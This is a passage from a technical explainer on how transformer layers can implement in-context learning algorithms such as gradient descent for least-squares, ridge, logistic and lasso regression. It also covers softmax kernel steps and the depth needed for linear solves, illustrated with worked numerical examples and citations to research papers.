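# Transformers as in-context learners of algorithms: how attention layers approximate linear solves and minimax objectives

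## What does it mean for a transformer to run an algorithm on its prompt?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to adapt to a new task from examples in its input, the prompt, while its weights stay fixed. It became widely known through large language models such as GPT-3. These models are transformers, networks that turn a sequence of items (tokens) into a list of vectors and revise those vectors layer by layer. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a prompt that pairs *maison* with *house* and *chat* with *cat*, then stops after *chien*. The model continues with *dog*.

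Translation makes a poor test of how this works, because the model may simply have met *chien* and *dog* together in training. Theorists therefore prefer numbers. Take the prompt

(1, 3), (2, 5), (3, 5), 4

in which the three pairs are the context examples and the lone 4 is the query, the new input x whose y the model must predict. A least-squares line through the origin has slope 2 and predicts 8. If the line may also have an intercept, the best fit has slope 1 and predicts 6⅓. Ridge regression, which pulls the slope towards zero, predicts 7 at one setting of its strength. All of these are sensible answers, and they disagree, so the number a transformer returns is evidence about the procedure that produced it.

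A transformer runs an algorithm on its prompt in a weak sense if its predictions match the algorithm's, at least approximately, on every prompt of some stated kind. In a stronger sense, the intermediate quantities match too. If the algorithm improves an estimate step by step, the transformer's vectors hold the successive estimates, or iterates, from layer to layer. In both senses, the weights are the same for every prompt. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that ordinary least squares also takes in a dataset and returns predictions. The difference is that a person wrote down least squares, while the transformer's procedure comes from pretraining, which optimises the weights over prompts from many sampled tasks.

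Research on this subject began with three papers from 2022. Garg and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on prompts of number pairs and found that the models predicted unseen linear functions about as well as least squares. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) and *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) then addressed how transformers do this. Each paper gives explicit weights that make a transformer carry out a known learning algorithm.

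Memorisation could not explain the first result. Garg and colleagues trained their model on 32 million random linear functions, and calculated that answering with the best match among them would leave an error of about 0.2. With 40 examples of 20-dimensional inputs in the prompt, the model's error was below 0.001.

### The prompt as a matrix

Inside the transformer, the prompt becomes a matrix with one column per token. A convenient layout, which Bai, Chen and colleagues, in *Transformers as Statisticians*, used in 2023, turns the example above into

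$$
H=\begin{bmatrix}
1&2&3&4\\
3&5&5&0\\
0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&0\\
1&1&1&1\\
1&1&1&0
\end{bmatrix}
$$

The top row holds the x values and the row below it holds the y values, with a zero in place of the query's missing y. The next rows, two in this example, start at zero and serve as working memory. The fifth row holds a constant, and the last row marks which columns are data and not the query. After the final layer, the prediction appears in the query's y entry, in the last column. If each x has d coordinates, it takes up d rows, and Bai and colleagues keep the total number of rows proportional to d.

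Papers lay out the prompt differently, which matters when comparing their results. Garg and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues put each x and each y in a separate column, so the model must first join each x to its y. Von Oswald and colleagues start with the pairs already joined. Hataya, Matsui and Imaizumi (2024) need an extra marker row in *Automatic Domain Adaptation by Transformers in In-Context Learning* because their prompts contain two datasets, one labeled and one unlabeled.

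### Attention and MLP blocks

A layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network). Each block adds its result to the columns it received, so earlier contents persist unless a later layer cancels them. Write $h_i$ for column i. An attention head has three weight matrices Q, K and V. It computes a score $s_{ij}=\langle Qh_i,Kh_j\rangle$ for each pair of columns, turns the score into a weight $a_{ij}$, and updates

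$$
h_i \leftarrow h_i+\sum_j a_{ij}\,Vh_j .
$$

With several heads, the block adds up their contributions. The kinds of attention in this literature differ only in how the score becomes a weight:

| Attention | Weight $a_{ij}$ |
|---|---|
| Linear | $s_{ij}$ |
| ReLU | $\max(0,s_{ij})/n$, with n the number of columns |
| Softmax | $e^{s_{ij}}/\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}$ |

The MLP block applies

$$
h_i \leftarrow h_i+W_2\max(0,W_1h_i)
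$$

to every column separately, with the same $W_1$ and $W_2$ each time. There is no sum over j in this formula. Information therefore travels between tokens only in the attention block, while the MLP block reworks what a single token already holds. Some papers leave the MLP out and study attention alone, and some add layer normalisation, which rescales a vector by the spread of its own entries.

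In the example, one linear head uses the constant row for its queries, the x row for its keys and the y row for its values, and writes its output to the first spare row. Every column of that row then contains the sum of the products xy, 1·3 + 2·5 + 3·5 + 4·0 = 28. A second head that uses x for its values as well should compute the sum of squares, 14, but it gives 30 because it also includes the square of the query column's x value, 4.

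The marker row lets ReLU attention exclude unmarked columns from the sums. The weights can subtract a large number from the score of any unmarked column, which makes the score negative, and the ReLU then sets it to zero. Dividing by n scales both sums equally, so their ratio doesn't change. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026) gets the same effect by masking the query out of the sums. Once 28 and 14 are in the same column, an MLP can approximate their quotient, the slope 2, without using any other token.

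Language models use softmax attention, usually with scaled-down scores, and most let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so a softmax head computes a weighted average. Linear attention weights can have any sign and size, which lets a head add up products of entries directly. Regression formulas consist largely of such sums, so proofs tend to use linear or ReLU attention.

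Replacing softmax attention with linear attention makes rather little difference to what a transformer *can* compute. Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, note that two ReLU heads reproduce a linear head exactly, since max(0, s) − max(0, −s) = s. They also show that two softmax attention layers, followed by a number of MLP layers that grows like log n for n examples, can approximate one linear attention layer. In their setting, this raises the depth from order log n to order log² n. These conversions don't show whether training with softmax would lead to the same algorithm.

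### Regression as a linear solve

For a line through the origin, least squares picks the slope w that minimises the sum of $(wx_i-y_i)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives 14w = 28. For inputs with d coordinates, stack the examples as the rows of a matrix X and the outputs in a vector y. Ridge regression minimises

$$
\sum_i (w^\top x_i-y_i)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2 ,
$$

and its solution satisfies

$$
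(X^\top X+\lambda I)\,w=X^\top y .
$$

Least squares is the case λ = 0. Both are linear solves, which find the w that satisfies Aw = b, where A and b come from the prompt. In the example, λ = 2 gives 16w = 28, so w = 1.75 and the prediction at 4 is 7. Appending a constant 1 to each input adds an intercept c, and the problem is still a linear solve. With λ = 0, the system is then 3c + 6w = 13 and 6c + 14w = 28, with solution w = 1 and c = 7/3.

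With λ = 0 the matrix may have no inverse, for instance when there are fewer examples than coordinates, and then many choices of w fit the data equally well. Any positive λ removes the problem. If the true w comes from a Gaussian distribution with variance τ² in each coordinate, and the outputs carry Gaussian noise of variance σ², then ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ² returns the average of w given the examples. Papers scale λ differently. Akyürek and colleagues add up the squared errors over the N examples, while Bai and colleagues average them, so the λ of 2 above becomes 2/3 in Bai and colleagues' convention.

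The fitted function is linear in x, and the equation is linear in w, but w depends nonlinearly on the prompt, because solving the equation amounts to inverting a matrix built from the examples. In one dimension the inverse is a division, but attention supplies only products and sums. Hagiwara describes gradient descent, which adjusts w in repeated small steps that reduce the error, as a way to get the effect of division from repeated multiplication and addition. This explains much of gradient descent's popularity in this literature, because attention can compute the steps and a deeper transformer has room for more of them.

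### Minimax objectives, and the other meaning of "minimax"

Least squares minimises over all its unknowns. A minimax objective is a function to be minimised over some variables and maximised over others. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses about the smallest example there is, which with u and v for the two variables reads

$$
\min_u\max_v\; uv .
$$

At u = v = 1, the product is 1. A smaller u would lower it and a larger v would raise it, so both sides can gain by moving. At u = v = 0, changing either one alone leaves the product at zero. A point like this, where neither side can gain by moving alone, is a saddle point. It may be hard to reach because each side's step changes the other side's problem.

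Hataya and colleagues study a practical case in which one part of a model, the feature extractor, turns inputs into features, and another, the discriminator, predicts from those features which of two datasets an input came from. Training maximises an objective over the discriminator's parameters and minimises it over the feature extractor's, so that the features reveal as little as possible about the source dataset.

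Statisticians also use "minimax" to describe learners. A method is minimax-optimal if its worst-case error, over all functions in some class, shrinks as fast as any method's could as the number of examples n grows. Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, and Ching and colleagues use the term in this sense. For functions of d variables with smoothness α (roughly, the number of derivatives that behave well), the best possible rate for the squared error is $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$. With α = 3 and d = 3, the rate is $n^{-2/3}$, so eight times as many examples cut the error bound to a quarter.

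Here the minimum is over possible learners and the maximum is over possible functions. Both are part of the theoretical analysis, not of what the transformer computes. The transformer that Ching and colleagues construct solves a weighted least-squares problem, which involves only minimisation. A paper can therefore have "minimax optimal" in its title without being about minimax objectives.

### Three claims that sound alike

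"Transformers implement gradient descent" can mean that suitable weights exist, that training finds such weights, or that a given model uses them. The literature often conflates these claims, though each needs a different kind of evidence.

Showing that suitable weights exist requires a construction, which is an explicit choice of weights and a proof that they work. Zhao calls this type of theorem "a possibility result, not a training guarantee". A good construction specifies which prompts it covers, how close the answer comes and how large the transformer must be. For example, the ridge-regression theorem of Bai and colleagues covers prompts for which the eigenvalues of $X^\top X/N$ lie between two fixed bounds and the norm of the solution $w$ is not too large. For these prompts, it guarantees a prediction within a chosen ε of the exact one. It gives no guarantee for other prompts or about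 training.

Showing that training finds the weights in a construction requires either a theorem about where the optimisation ends up or a comparison of the construction with the weights from several training runs, each with a different random start. Kim and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent always reaches the best possible weights for a single layer of linear attention, but they call it unclear how the algorithms in multi-layer constructions may be learned. In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues had already remarked that it was not clear optimisation would find Akyürek and colleagues' construction, and they offered a simpler one that their own trained models matched.

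Some theorems about pretrained transformers do not show that training will find the transformer they describe. Ching and colleagues prove their error rate for a transformer that minimises the average error on the pretraining data, or whose error is close enough to that minimum. They say that computing the minimiser is typically intractable, and they do not analyse the dynamics of training.

The claim that a given model uses a particular algorithm is the hardest to establish. Good predictions are not enough, because different algorithms can give the same answer. For example, gradient descent run for long enough and an exact solve both reach the same least-squares w. Akyürek and colleagues therefore compared models with textbook methods on prompts where the methods disagree, and also checked whether quantities such as w could be decoded from the model's internal vectors. An intervention gives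 stronger evidence. The experimenter alters the supposed internal quantity and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm.

Even passing an intervention test doesn't always show that a network runs a particular algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network if the map between the network's vectors and the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments, untrained networks with random weights passed the test almost perfectly. A persuasive test therefore has to restrict the map in advance, for instance to linear functions.

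Hagiwara's experiment shows that a transformer that can implement an algorithm may not learn it in training, even when the task is fitting a straight line to number pairs. Hagiwara's construction, a two-layer, attention-only transformer, computes the least-squares prediction almost exactly, using layer normalisation to divide by the variance of the inputs. Hagiwara then trained the same architecture ten times and checked whether the scaling inside the normalisation step tracked that division. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in two runs. A network with a low correlation may still divide somewhere else. Two of the runs had nearly the same test error, about 0.0001, but correlations of 0.99 and 0.35, so accuracy would not have shown which networks followed the construction.

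## How does one layer take a step of gradient descent?

Gradient descent improves an estimate by moving it a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For least squares, von Oswald and colleagues average the squared errors over the N context examples and halve the result:

$$
L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w^\top x_i-y_i)^2 .
$$

A step of size η then changes w by

$$
\Delta w=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w^\top x_i-y_i)\,x_i .
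$$

The transformer has to return a prediction for the query input $x_q$, so what matters is how the step changes that prediction:

$$
\Delta w^\top x_q=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-w^\top x_i)\,(x_i^\top x_q).
$$

This is the formula of a linear attention head, which sums score times value over the tokens. The score is $x_i^\top x_q$, so the matrix Q picks out the x rows of the query column and K picks out the x rows of column i. The other factor, $y_i-w^\top x_i$, is the residual under the current w. The matrix V supplies this residual, multiplied by the constant η/N. When w = 0, the residual is $y_i$, so V only has to copy the y row and scale it by η/N.

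If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on the line y = 2x, the gradient is ½[(w − 2)·1 + (2w − 4)·2] = 2.5(w − 2). With η = 0.2, each step halves the distance from w to 2. Starting from w = 0, the estimate goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. For a query of 3, the predictions after these steps are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching 6. In the first step, the head computes scores of 3 and 6 and values of 0.2 and 0.4, so its output is 3·0.2 + 6·0.4 = 3, which matches the first prediction.

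Many other weights compute the same gradient step, because Q and K affect the output only through their product, and doubling the scores while halving the values leaves the output unchanged. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore correct for such rescaling before they compare trained weights with their own.

The weights fix the step size η, so it is the same for every prompt. Pretraining can choose a value that works well on average but fails on a particular prompt. The examples (2, 4) and (4, 8) lie on the same line as before, but with η = 0.2 and a start at 0, w alternates between 0 and 4 forever. With larger inputs, it diverges. Bai and colleagues therefore restrict their guarantee to prompts where the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix is at most 2/η. Here that limit is 10, and this prompt's eigenvalue is exactly 10. The step size can also be wrong when the number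 of examples changes. If the weights contain η/N for N = 2, a prompt with four examples gets twice the intended step unless the attention divides by the prompt's length.

### Two places to keep the estimate

A second step needs the residuals at the new w, so the first layer has to leave some record of its progress. Von Oswald and colleagues keep it in the labels. Their head acts on every column and subtracts $\Delta w^\top x_i$ from the y entry, which leaves the part of the label that still needs explaining. In the example, the y entries develop like this:

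| | x = 1 | x = 2 | Query, x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 |
| After layer 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 |

The number w is not stored in the table. The query's entry starts at zero and goes through the same subtraction as the others, so it becomes the negative of the prediction. A final output matrix then flips the sign.

The query must not act as a third example. Including it is harmless in layer 1 because its y entry is zero. In layer 2, it would act as the example (3, −3), whose product of −9 outweighs the 1 + 4 from the real examples, so the step would go in the wrong direction. Von Oswald and colleagues avoid this by leaving the query column out of the keys and values, which differs slightly from ordinary attention.

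Bai and colleagues instead write w into the spare rows of every column. In their attention head, the residual is the score and $x_j$ is the value. A column's query vector contains its copy of w and a constant, the key vector of column j contains $x_j$ and $y_j$, and their inner product is $w^\top x_j-y_j$. The head sums the $x_j$, weighted by these scores, to get the gradient, then multiplies it by −η and adds the result to the rows that hold w. After the last step, one more layer computes $w^\top x_q$, so L steps take L + 1 layers.

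All columns share the same Q, K and V, so each ends up with a copy of w. Only the query column's copy affects the prediction, since neither the keys nor the values contain w. Having a copy in every column helps in models where a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Bai and colleagues show that, with a small change to the normalisation, the column that follows the first j examples performs gradient descent on exactly those j.

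Updating the labels doesn't carry over as well, because the layer would subtract from each example's label a fit based only on that example and the ones before it. The next layer would then add up residuals from different fits. In the worked example, the first label would fall to 1.8 instead of 1, and the second prediction would be 4.74 instead of 4.5.

Overwriting the labels with residuals needs no extra rows, while storing the iterate w explicitly takes d of them, but overwriting loses the original labels. Plain least squares doesn't need them again, because the next step uses only the residual. Ridge regression does, because each step also shrinks w by a constant factor, so computing the new residual requires both the original label and the old residual. A spare row could keep the original labels, but von Oswald and colleagues leave this kind of regularisation to later work.

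### What ReLU scores add

The constructions of Bai and colleagues use ReLU attention, with σ(z) = max(0, z), so they need a pair of heads to recover a linear score z as σ(z) − σ(−z). At w = 1, the residual scores $wx_j-y_j$ in the example are −1 and −2. Both are negative, so the first head outputs zero. The second head's scores are 1 and 2, so it adds 0.1·(1·1 + 2·2) = 0.5 to w, which gives 1.5 as before. ReLU attention divides by the number of columns, N + 1, so V contains a factor of (N + 1)/N to turn the result into an average over the examples.

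The cut-off also keeps the query column from being treated as an example. At w = 1, that column would otherwise count as the example (3, 0), with a residual of 3, and pull w down by 0.9. Bai and colleagues mask it out with the marker row, whose entry $t_j$ is 1 for examples and 0 for the query. The query vector contains −2 and the key vector contains $R(1-t_j)$, so their product lowers the query column's score by 2R and leaves the examples' scores unchanged. R bounds the size of the labels and of the predictions $w^\top x_j$, so subtracting 2R makes the query column's score negative if the scores are scaled to lie between −R and R.

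Such theorems bound the inputs, the labels and the solution partly because the mask fails if a query is so large that its score exceeds 2R, and the query then contributes to the gradient. This mask doesn't work in linear attention, because subtracting a large number from a score only gives the token a large negative weight.

ReLU heads can also single out one token. The combination σ(z − 1) − 2σ(z) + σ(z + 1) equals 1 at z = 0 and 0 at every other integer. If z is the difference between two tokens' pair numbers, three heads let a token read only from its own pair. Bai and colleagues use this in a two-layer transformer that takes a prompt with each x and y in separate columns and copies each x into its y's column. The gradient steps can then start from the joined layout.

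### Gradients of other losses

Squared error is a convenient case, because its gradient contains the plain difference between prediction and label. Let ℓ(p, y) be any loss for a prediction p and a label y. The gradient of the average loss is

$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\partial_p\ell(w^\top x_i,\,y_i)\,x_i ,
$$

where $\partial_p\ell$ is the derivative with respect to the prediction. Only this one factor differs from least squares. In logistic regression, which predicts labels that are 0 or 1, it equals S(p) − y, with S(p) = 1/(1 + e^(−p)) as the predicted probability of a 1. No single linear or ReLU score has this curved shape, but several ReLU scores can add up to something close.

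Bai and colleagues make this precise with the following definition. A sum of ReLUs is a function

$$
f(p,y)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}c_m\,\sigma(a_mp+b_my+d_m)
$$

with $|a_m|+|b_m|+|d_m|\le 1$ for every m and $\sum_m|c_m|\le C$. A function g is (ε, R, M, C)-approximable if some f of this form stays within ε of g whenever p and y both lie between −R and R. The derivative of the squared error, p − y, equals 2σ((p − y)/2) − 2σ((y − p)/2), so M = 2 and C = 4 achieve ε = 0.

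Each of the M terms becomes one attention head. In head m, the query vector of a column contains $a_mw$, $b_m$, $d_m$ and −2, and the key vector of column j contains $x_j$, $y_j$, 1 and $R(1-t_j)$. The resulting score is

$$
\sigma\big(a_mw^\top x_j+b_my_j+d_m-2R(1-t_j)\big).
$$

Head $m$'s value is $x_j$ times $-\eta c_m(N+1)/N$, and the head writes it into the rows that hold $w$. Together the heads subtract $(\eta/N) \sum_j f(w^\top x_j, y_j)\,x_j$ from $w$. If $B$ bounds the length of the inputs, the new estimate is within $\eta\varepsilon B$ of the exact gradient step, because $f$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true derivative.

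For logistic regression, a crude version needs only three heads. The function σ(p/4 + ½) − σ(p/4 − ½) is a ramp that rises linearly from 0 at p = −2 to 1 at p = 2, and it differs from S(p) by at most 0.12. A third term, −σ(y), gives the label exactly because y is never negative. The first step is exact when it starts from w = 0, because every p is then zero and the ramp and S(p) both equal ½.

Higher accuracy requires more heads. Bai and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently smooth derivative, on the order of 1/ε² heads are enough to reach error ε, up to a logarithmic factor. Halving the error then takes about four times as many heads, whereas their construction for ridge regression never needs more than three. The bound is loose for logistic regression, where the only curved part is a function of one variable. Approximating such a curve with M straight pieces gives an error that falls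 like 1/M², so about 1/√ε heads would be enough. Ignoring constants, that is 10 heads instead of 10,000 at ε = 0.01.

The model fitted to the examples in the prompt can also be nonlinear. Bai and colleagues build a transformer that performs approximate gradient descent on a small two-layer neural network, using two transformer layers for each step.

### What the MLP block adds

None of the steps so far uses an MLP, and Bai and colleagues' transformers for ridge and logistic regression use only attention. An MLP processes one column at a time, so it cannot sum a gradient over examples, but it can change the objective whose gradient is computed.

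If an MLP comes before the attention block, it can replace each $x_i$ by a vector of features $m(x_i)$. The same head as before then takes a step on

$$
\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(w^\top m(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 .
$$

No line through the origin fits the examples (1, 1) and (2, 4), for instance, but with x² as the feature, w = 1 fits both. The score is now $m(x_i)^\top m(x_q)$, the inner product of the two inputs' features. Such a function is called a kernel, and it measures how similar the inputs are.

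Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves with random amplitude and phase, with ten examples of each in the prompt. They compared an MLP followed by a linear attention layer with an MLP followed by one explicit gradient step on the output weights. When the two systems started training from the same random MLP weights, their learned functions nearly matched both before and after the step. The experiment departs slightly from the theory because its MLPs transformed the labels as well as the inputs.

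Attention can also build features. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses ReLU attention and position codes to multiply chosen entries while ignoring all other columns. This constructs the powers 1, x, x² and so on exactly. A ReLU MLP can only approximate x² because its output is piecewise linear.

The last layer of Hsu and colleagues' model takes a single gradient descent step from zero, but with a matrix in place of the step size η. This matrix, which is part of the weights, is the inverse of the average of $m(x)m(x)^\top$ over the distribution of inputs. The prediction approaches the polynomial fit as the number of examples from that distribution grows. On a short prompt, the average over the examples may be rather different from the average over the distribution, so the prediction may differ from the polynomial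 fit.

An MLP can also compute the loss derivative in place of the extra heads. If each column stores its current prediction $p_j$ next to its original label $y_j$, an MLP with M hidden units can compute the sum of ReLUs f($p_j$, $y_j$). A single linear head with score $x_i^\top x_j$ and value −(η/N)f($p_j$, $y_j$) then updates the predictions in all columns, provided that the query contributes no value. For the logistic ramp, three hidden units replace three heads.

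After a gradient step, the estimate may need a correction that depends on w alone. If each coordinate has to stay between −B and B, an MLP can clip it by the formula

$$
w\leftarrow w-\sigma(w-B)+\sigma(-w-B).
$$

With B = 1.6, the third estimate in the worked example would drop from 1.75 to 1.6, and the first two would not change. This is a projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point in the set. A ReLU MLP can compute the projection onto a box exactly, using two hidden units per coordinate, but it can only approximate the projection onto a ball in two or more dimensions because the ball's boundary is curved.

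The lasso, a form of regression that favours solutions with many zeros, needs a similar correction. It adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Proximal gradient descent handles this penalty by following each gradient step on the squared error with a soft-thresholding step, which moves every coefficient towards zero by ηλ and stops at zero. If ηλ = 0.1, then 1.75 becomes 1.65 and 0.05 becomes 0. Bai and colleagues show that an MLP with four hidden units per coefficient computes the soft-thresholding step exactly.

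*Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) combines features and soft thresholding to cover a much larger family of tasks. The features are ramps like the one above, each rising along its own direction in input space. The directions and thresholds come from a random draw that depends on the family of functions but not on the task in the prompt. If the functions' Fourier transforms satisfy a bound that limits how wildly the functions can oscillate, each function in the family can be approximated by a weighted sum of n such ramps, and the absolute values of the weights have a small sum. The lasso is well suited to finding such weights.

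The task may therefore be highly nonlinear, but the problem that the layers solve is still convex, so it has no poor local minima. Li and colleagues use two layers for each proximal step, with attention weights that are a logistic function of the score. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound on the squared error contains the terms 1/√N, n/L and one that falls like 1/n, where N is the number of examples, L is the number of layers and n is the number of features. Adding features without adding layers eventually makes the bound worse. They leave open whether pretraining would find such features.

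### Starting from somewhere other than zero

Every first step so far began at $w = 0$. The attention head from von Oswald and colleagues can in principle begin at another $w_0$, because V can compute $y_i-w_0^\top x_i$. But the query column must then start with $-w_0^\top x_q$ in its y entry, where an ordinary prompt has a zero. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (Zhang, Wu and Bartlett, 2024) shows that an MLP can supply this missing term, even without a ReLU.

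Suppose the step should start at 1.5 in the worked example. The attention block puts 3 into the query's y entry, as it did before. At the same time, it subtracts 0.1·(1² + 2²)·3 = 1.5 from the query's x entry, which falls from 3 to 1.5. The MLP then adds 1.5 times the x entry to the y entry, and 3 + 1.5·1.5 = 5.25. This is the prediction for w = 1.75, the point that one gradient step from 1.5 reaches. In general, the block predicts with

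$$
\beta-\Gamma\,\frac{1}{N}X^\top(X\beta-y),
$$

where β is the learned starting point and Γ is a matrix of step sizes. The MLP holds β and the attention block holds Γ.

A good starting point matters when the tasks have something in common. Zhang and colleagues draw the true w for each prompt from a Gaussian with mean β*. With the MLP, the smallest achievable average error doesn't depend on β*, but for a single layer of linear attention alone, that error is larger by at least 2/(3(N + 1)) times β*ᵀHβ*, where H is the covariance matrix of the inputs. They also prove that every linear block with the smallest possible error is effectively a gradient step of this kind.

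They saw a similar effect when they trained GPT-2, a small language-model architecture, from scratch on regression prompts. The prompts had 40 examples with 20-dimensional inputs and no noise. When β* was zero, the loss was 0.003 with MLPs and 0.024 without them. When every entry of β* was 10, the loss was 0.013 with MLPs and 8.871 without them.

The theorem doesn't predict these numbers, since the GPT-2 models had six layers of softmax attention. For a single linear layer in the same setting, it gives a gap of at least 32.5. Removing the MLPs also removes most of the network's nonlinearity and many of its parameters, so the experiment doesn't show that a missing starting point causes the whole loss.

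### What softmax attention computes

A softmax head computes a weighted average, so it can't simply use dot products as weights. With features in place of the raw inputs, however, one gradient step from zero predicts

$$
\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,k(x_i,x_q),
$$

where k is the kernel. Labels count for more if their inputs resemble the query. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, use this formula to show how one softmax head can take a gradient step in classification.

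In their setting, each label $y_i$ is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A matrix W turns an input into one score per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. At W = 0, all J classes have probability 1/J, so a gradient step gives the query the class scores

$$
\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(y_i-\frac{1}{J}\mathbf 1\Big)\,x_i^\top x_q .
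$$

The 1/J term adds the same number to every class score, which doesn't change the probabilities, so we can drop it. The rest is the linear head from the start of this section, with one-hot vectors as labels. Replacing $x_i^\top x_q$ with a kernel gives a gradient step on the same loss in the kernel's feature space, which may be infinite-dimensional.

The kernel that leads to softmax is the Gaussian one, $k(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\nu^2}$, where ν sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If all inputs have length 1, then $\|x-x'\|^2=2-2x^\top x'$, and the kernel equals a constant times $e^{x^\top x'/\nu^2}$. This is the numerator of a softmax attention weight. The denominator can go into the step size:

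$$
\eta(x_q)=\frac{c\,N\,e^{1/\nu^2}}{\sum_i e^{x_i^\top x_q/\nu^2}} ,
$$

with c a constant in the weights. One softmax head therefore takes one kernel gradient step whose size depends on the prompt. With ν² = ½, the step size is c if all the examples coincide with the query. If they all lie on the opposite side of the sphere, it is about 55 times as large. Dragutinović and colleagues found that softmax attention outperformed linear attention on the harder versions of their task, and that the shape of the kernel and the adaptive step size were both important.

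The same average also comes from a loss in which the kernel weights the examples. Suppose the labels are numbers, and choose a single number u for the query by minimising

$$
\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{N}k(x_i,x_q)\,(u-y_i)^2 .
$$

At u = 0 the slope is $-\sum_i k(x_i,x_q)y_i$. A gradient step of size $1/\sum_i k(x_i,x_q)$ from there gives the kernel-weighted average of the labels, which is both the exact minimizer and the output of the softmax head.

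Under either reading, this is "gradient descent" in a looser sense than in the linear case. Ordinary gradient descent produces one set of weights for all queries, whereas here each query has its own step size or its own loss. The result also depends on input vectors of equal length, which Dragutinović and colleagues justify by the layer normalisation in most transformers. In addition, a softmax head that only averages the labels can't predict a value outside their range. Given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), it predicts a value between 2 and 4 for every query, while the line through them gives 6 at x = 3. A larger c would raise that prediction, but it would also scale up the predictions for all other prompts.

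## How many layers does it take to solve a linear system?

If one layer takes one step of gradient descent, the depth of a construction comes down to a count of steps. For least squares, the count depends on the accuracy required and on the condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue of the system's matrix divided by its smallest. Write

$$
A=\frac1N X^\top X,\qquad b=\frac1N X^\top y .
$$

The gradient of the loss at w is then Aw − b, and a gradient step becomes

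$$
w\leftarrow w+\eta\,(b-Aw).
$$

This update is Richardson iteration, a method for solving Aw = b. The vector b − Aw measures how far the current w is from satisfying the equations.

Let w* be the exact solution. Since b = Aw*, each step multiplies the error w − w* by the matrix I − ηA, which scales the error's component along an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ by 1 − ημ. A small η barely shrinks the components with small μ, while an η above 2/μ makes the corresponding component grow. The best fixed step size, η = 2/(μ_min + μ_max), shrinks the error equally at both ends of the spectrum, by the factor (κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

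Suppose the eigenvalues lie between 1 and 100, so that κ = 100. The best step size is 2/101 and the factor is 99/101, or about 0.98. Cutting the error a thousandfold takes

$$
k\ge\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln(101/99)}=\frac{6.908}{0.0200}\approx 345.4
$$

steps, which means 346. For large κ, the count is close to (κ/2) ln 1000. Doubling κ therefore doubles the depth, and so does asking for a millionfold reduction instead of a thousandfold one.

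Bai and colleagues give such a count for their ridge-regression construction. If the eigenvalues of A lie between α and β, the inputs have length at most $B_x$ and the solution has length at most $B_w/2$, the following depth is enough for a prediction within ε of the exact one:

$$
L=\Big\lceil 2\kappa\,\ln\frac{B_xB_w}{2\varepsilon}\Big\rceil+1,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\beta+\lambda}{\alpha+\lambda}.
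$$

The largest prediction that these assumptions allow is $B_xB_w/2$, so the fraction inside the logarithm is the factor by which the layers must reduce the error. For κ = 100 and a thousandfold reduction, the formula gives 1,383 layers. This is about four times the earlier count, because the bound contains 2κ where the best fixed step needs only about κ/2.

The ridge penalty adds λ to every eigenvalue, which lowers κ. With eigenvalues between 1 and 100, λ = 10 gives κ = 110/11 = 10, and the bound drops to 140 layers. When the inputs are standard Gaussian, the noise is Gaussian, and w is Gaussian with variance 1/d in each coordinate, ridge regression with the right λ is the best possible predictor. Bai and colleagues show that, in this setting, a depth of order log(1/ε) brings the average error within ε of the optimum. The result holds even with ten times as many coordinates as examples,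 because the penalty keeps κ bounded.

### One polynomial for every prompt

Better step sizes can save many layers. Start at w = 0 and let each layer have its own step size. The first two estimates are

$$
\eta_1 b\qquad\text{and}\qquad(\eta_1+\eta_2)\,b-\eta_1\eta_2\,Ab .
$$

Every further layer multiplies by A once more, so after k layers the estimate is a combination of b, Ab, A²b and so on up to $A^{k-1}b$. All such combinations form a Krylov subspace. The remaining error is −p(A)w*, where

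$$
p(\mu)=(1-\eta_1\mu)(1-\eta_2\mu)\cdots(1-\eta_k\mu).
$$

This polynomial equals 1 at μ = 0, whatever the step sizes are. Pretraining fixes its coefficients before the prompt supplies A and b, so a construction that works for every A with eigenvalues between 1 and 100 needs one polynomial that is small on that whole interval.

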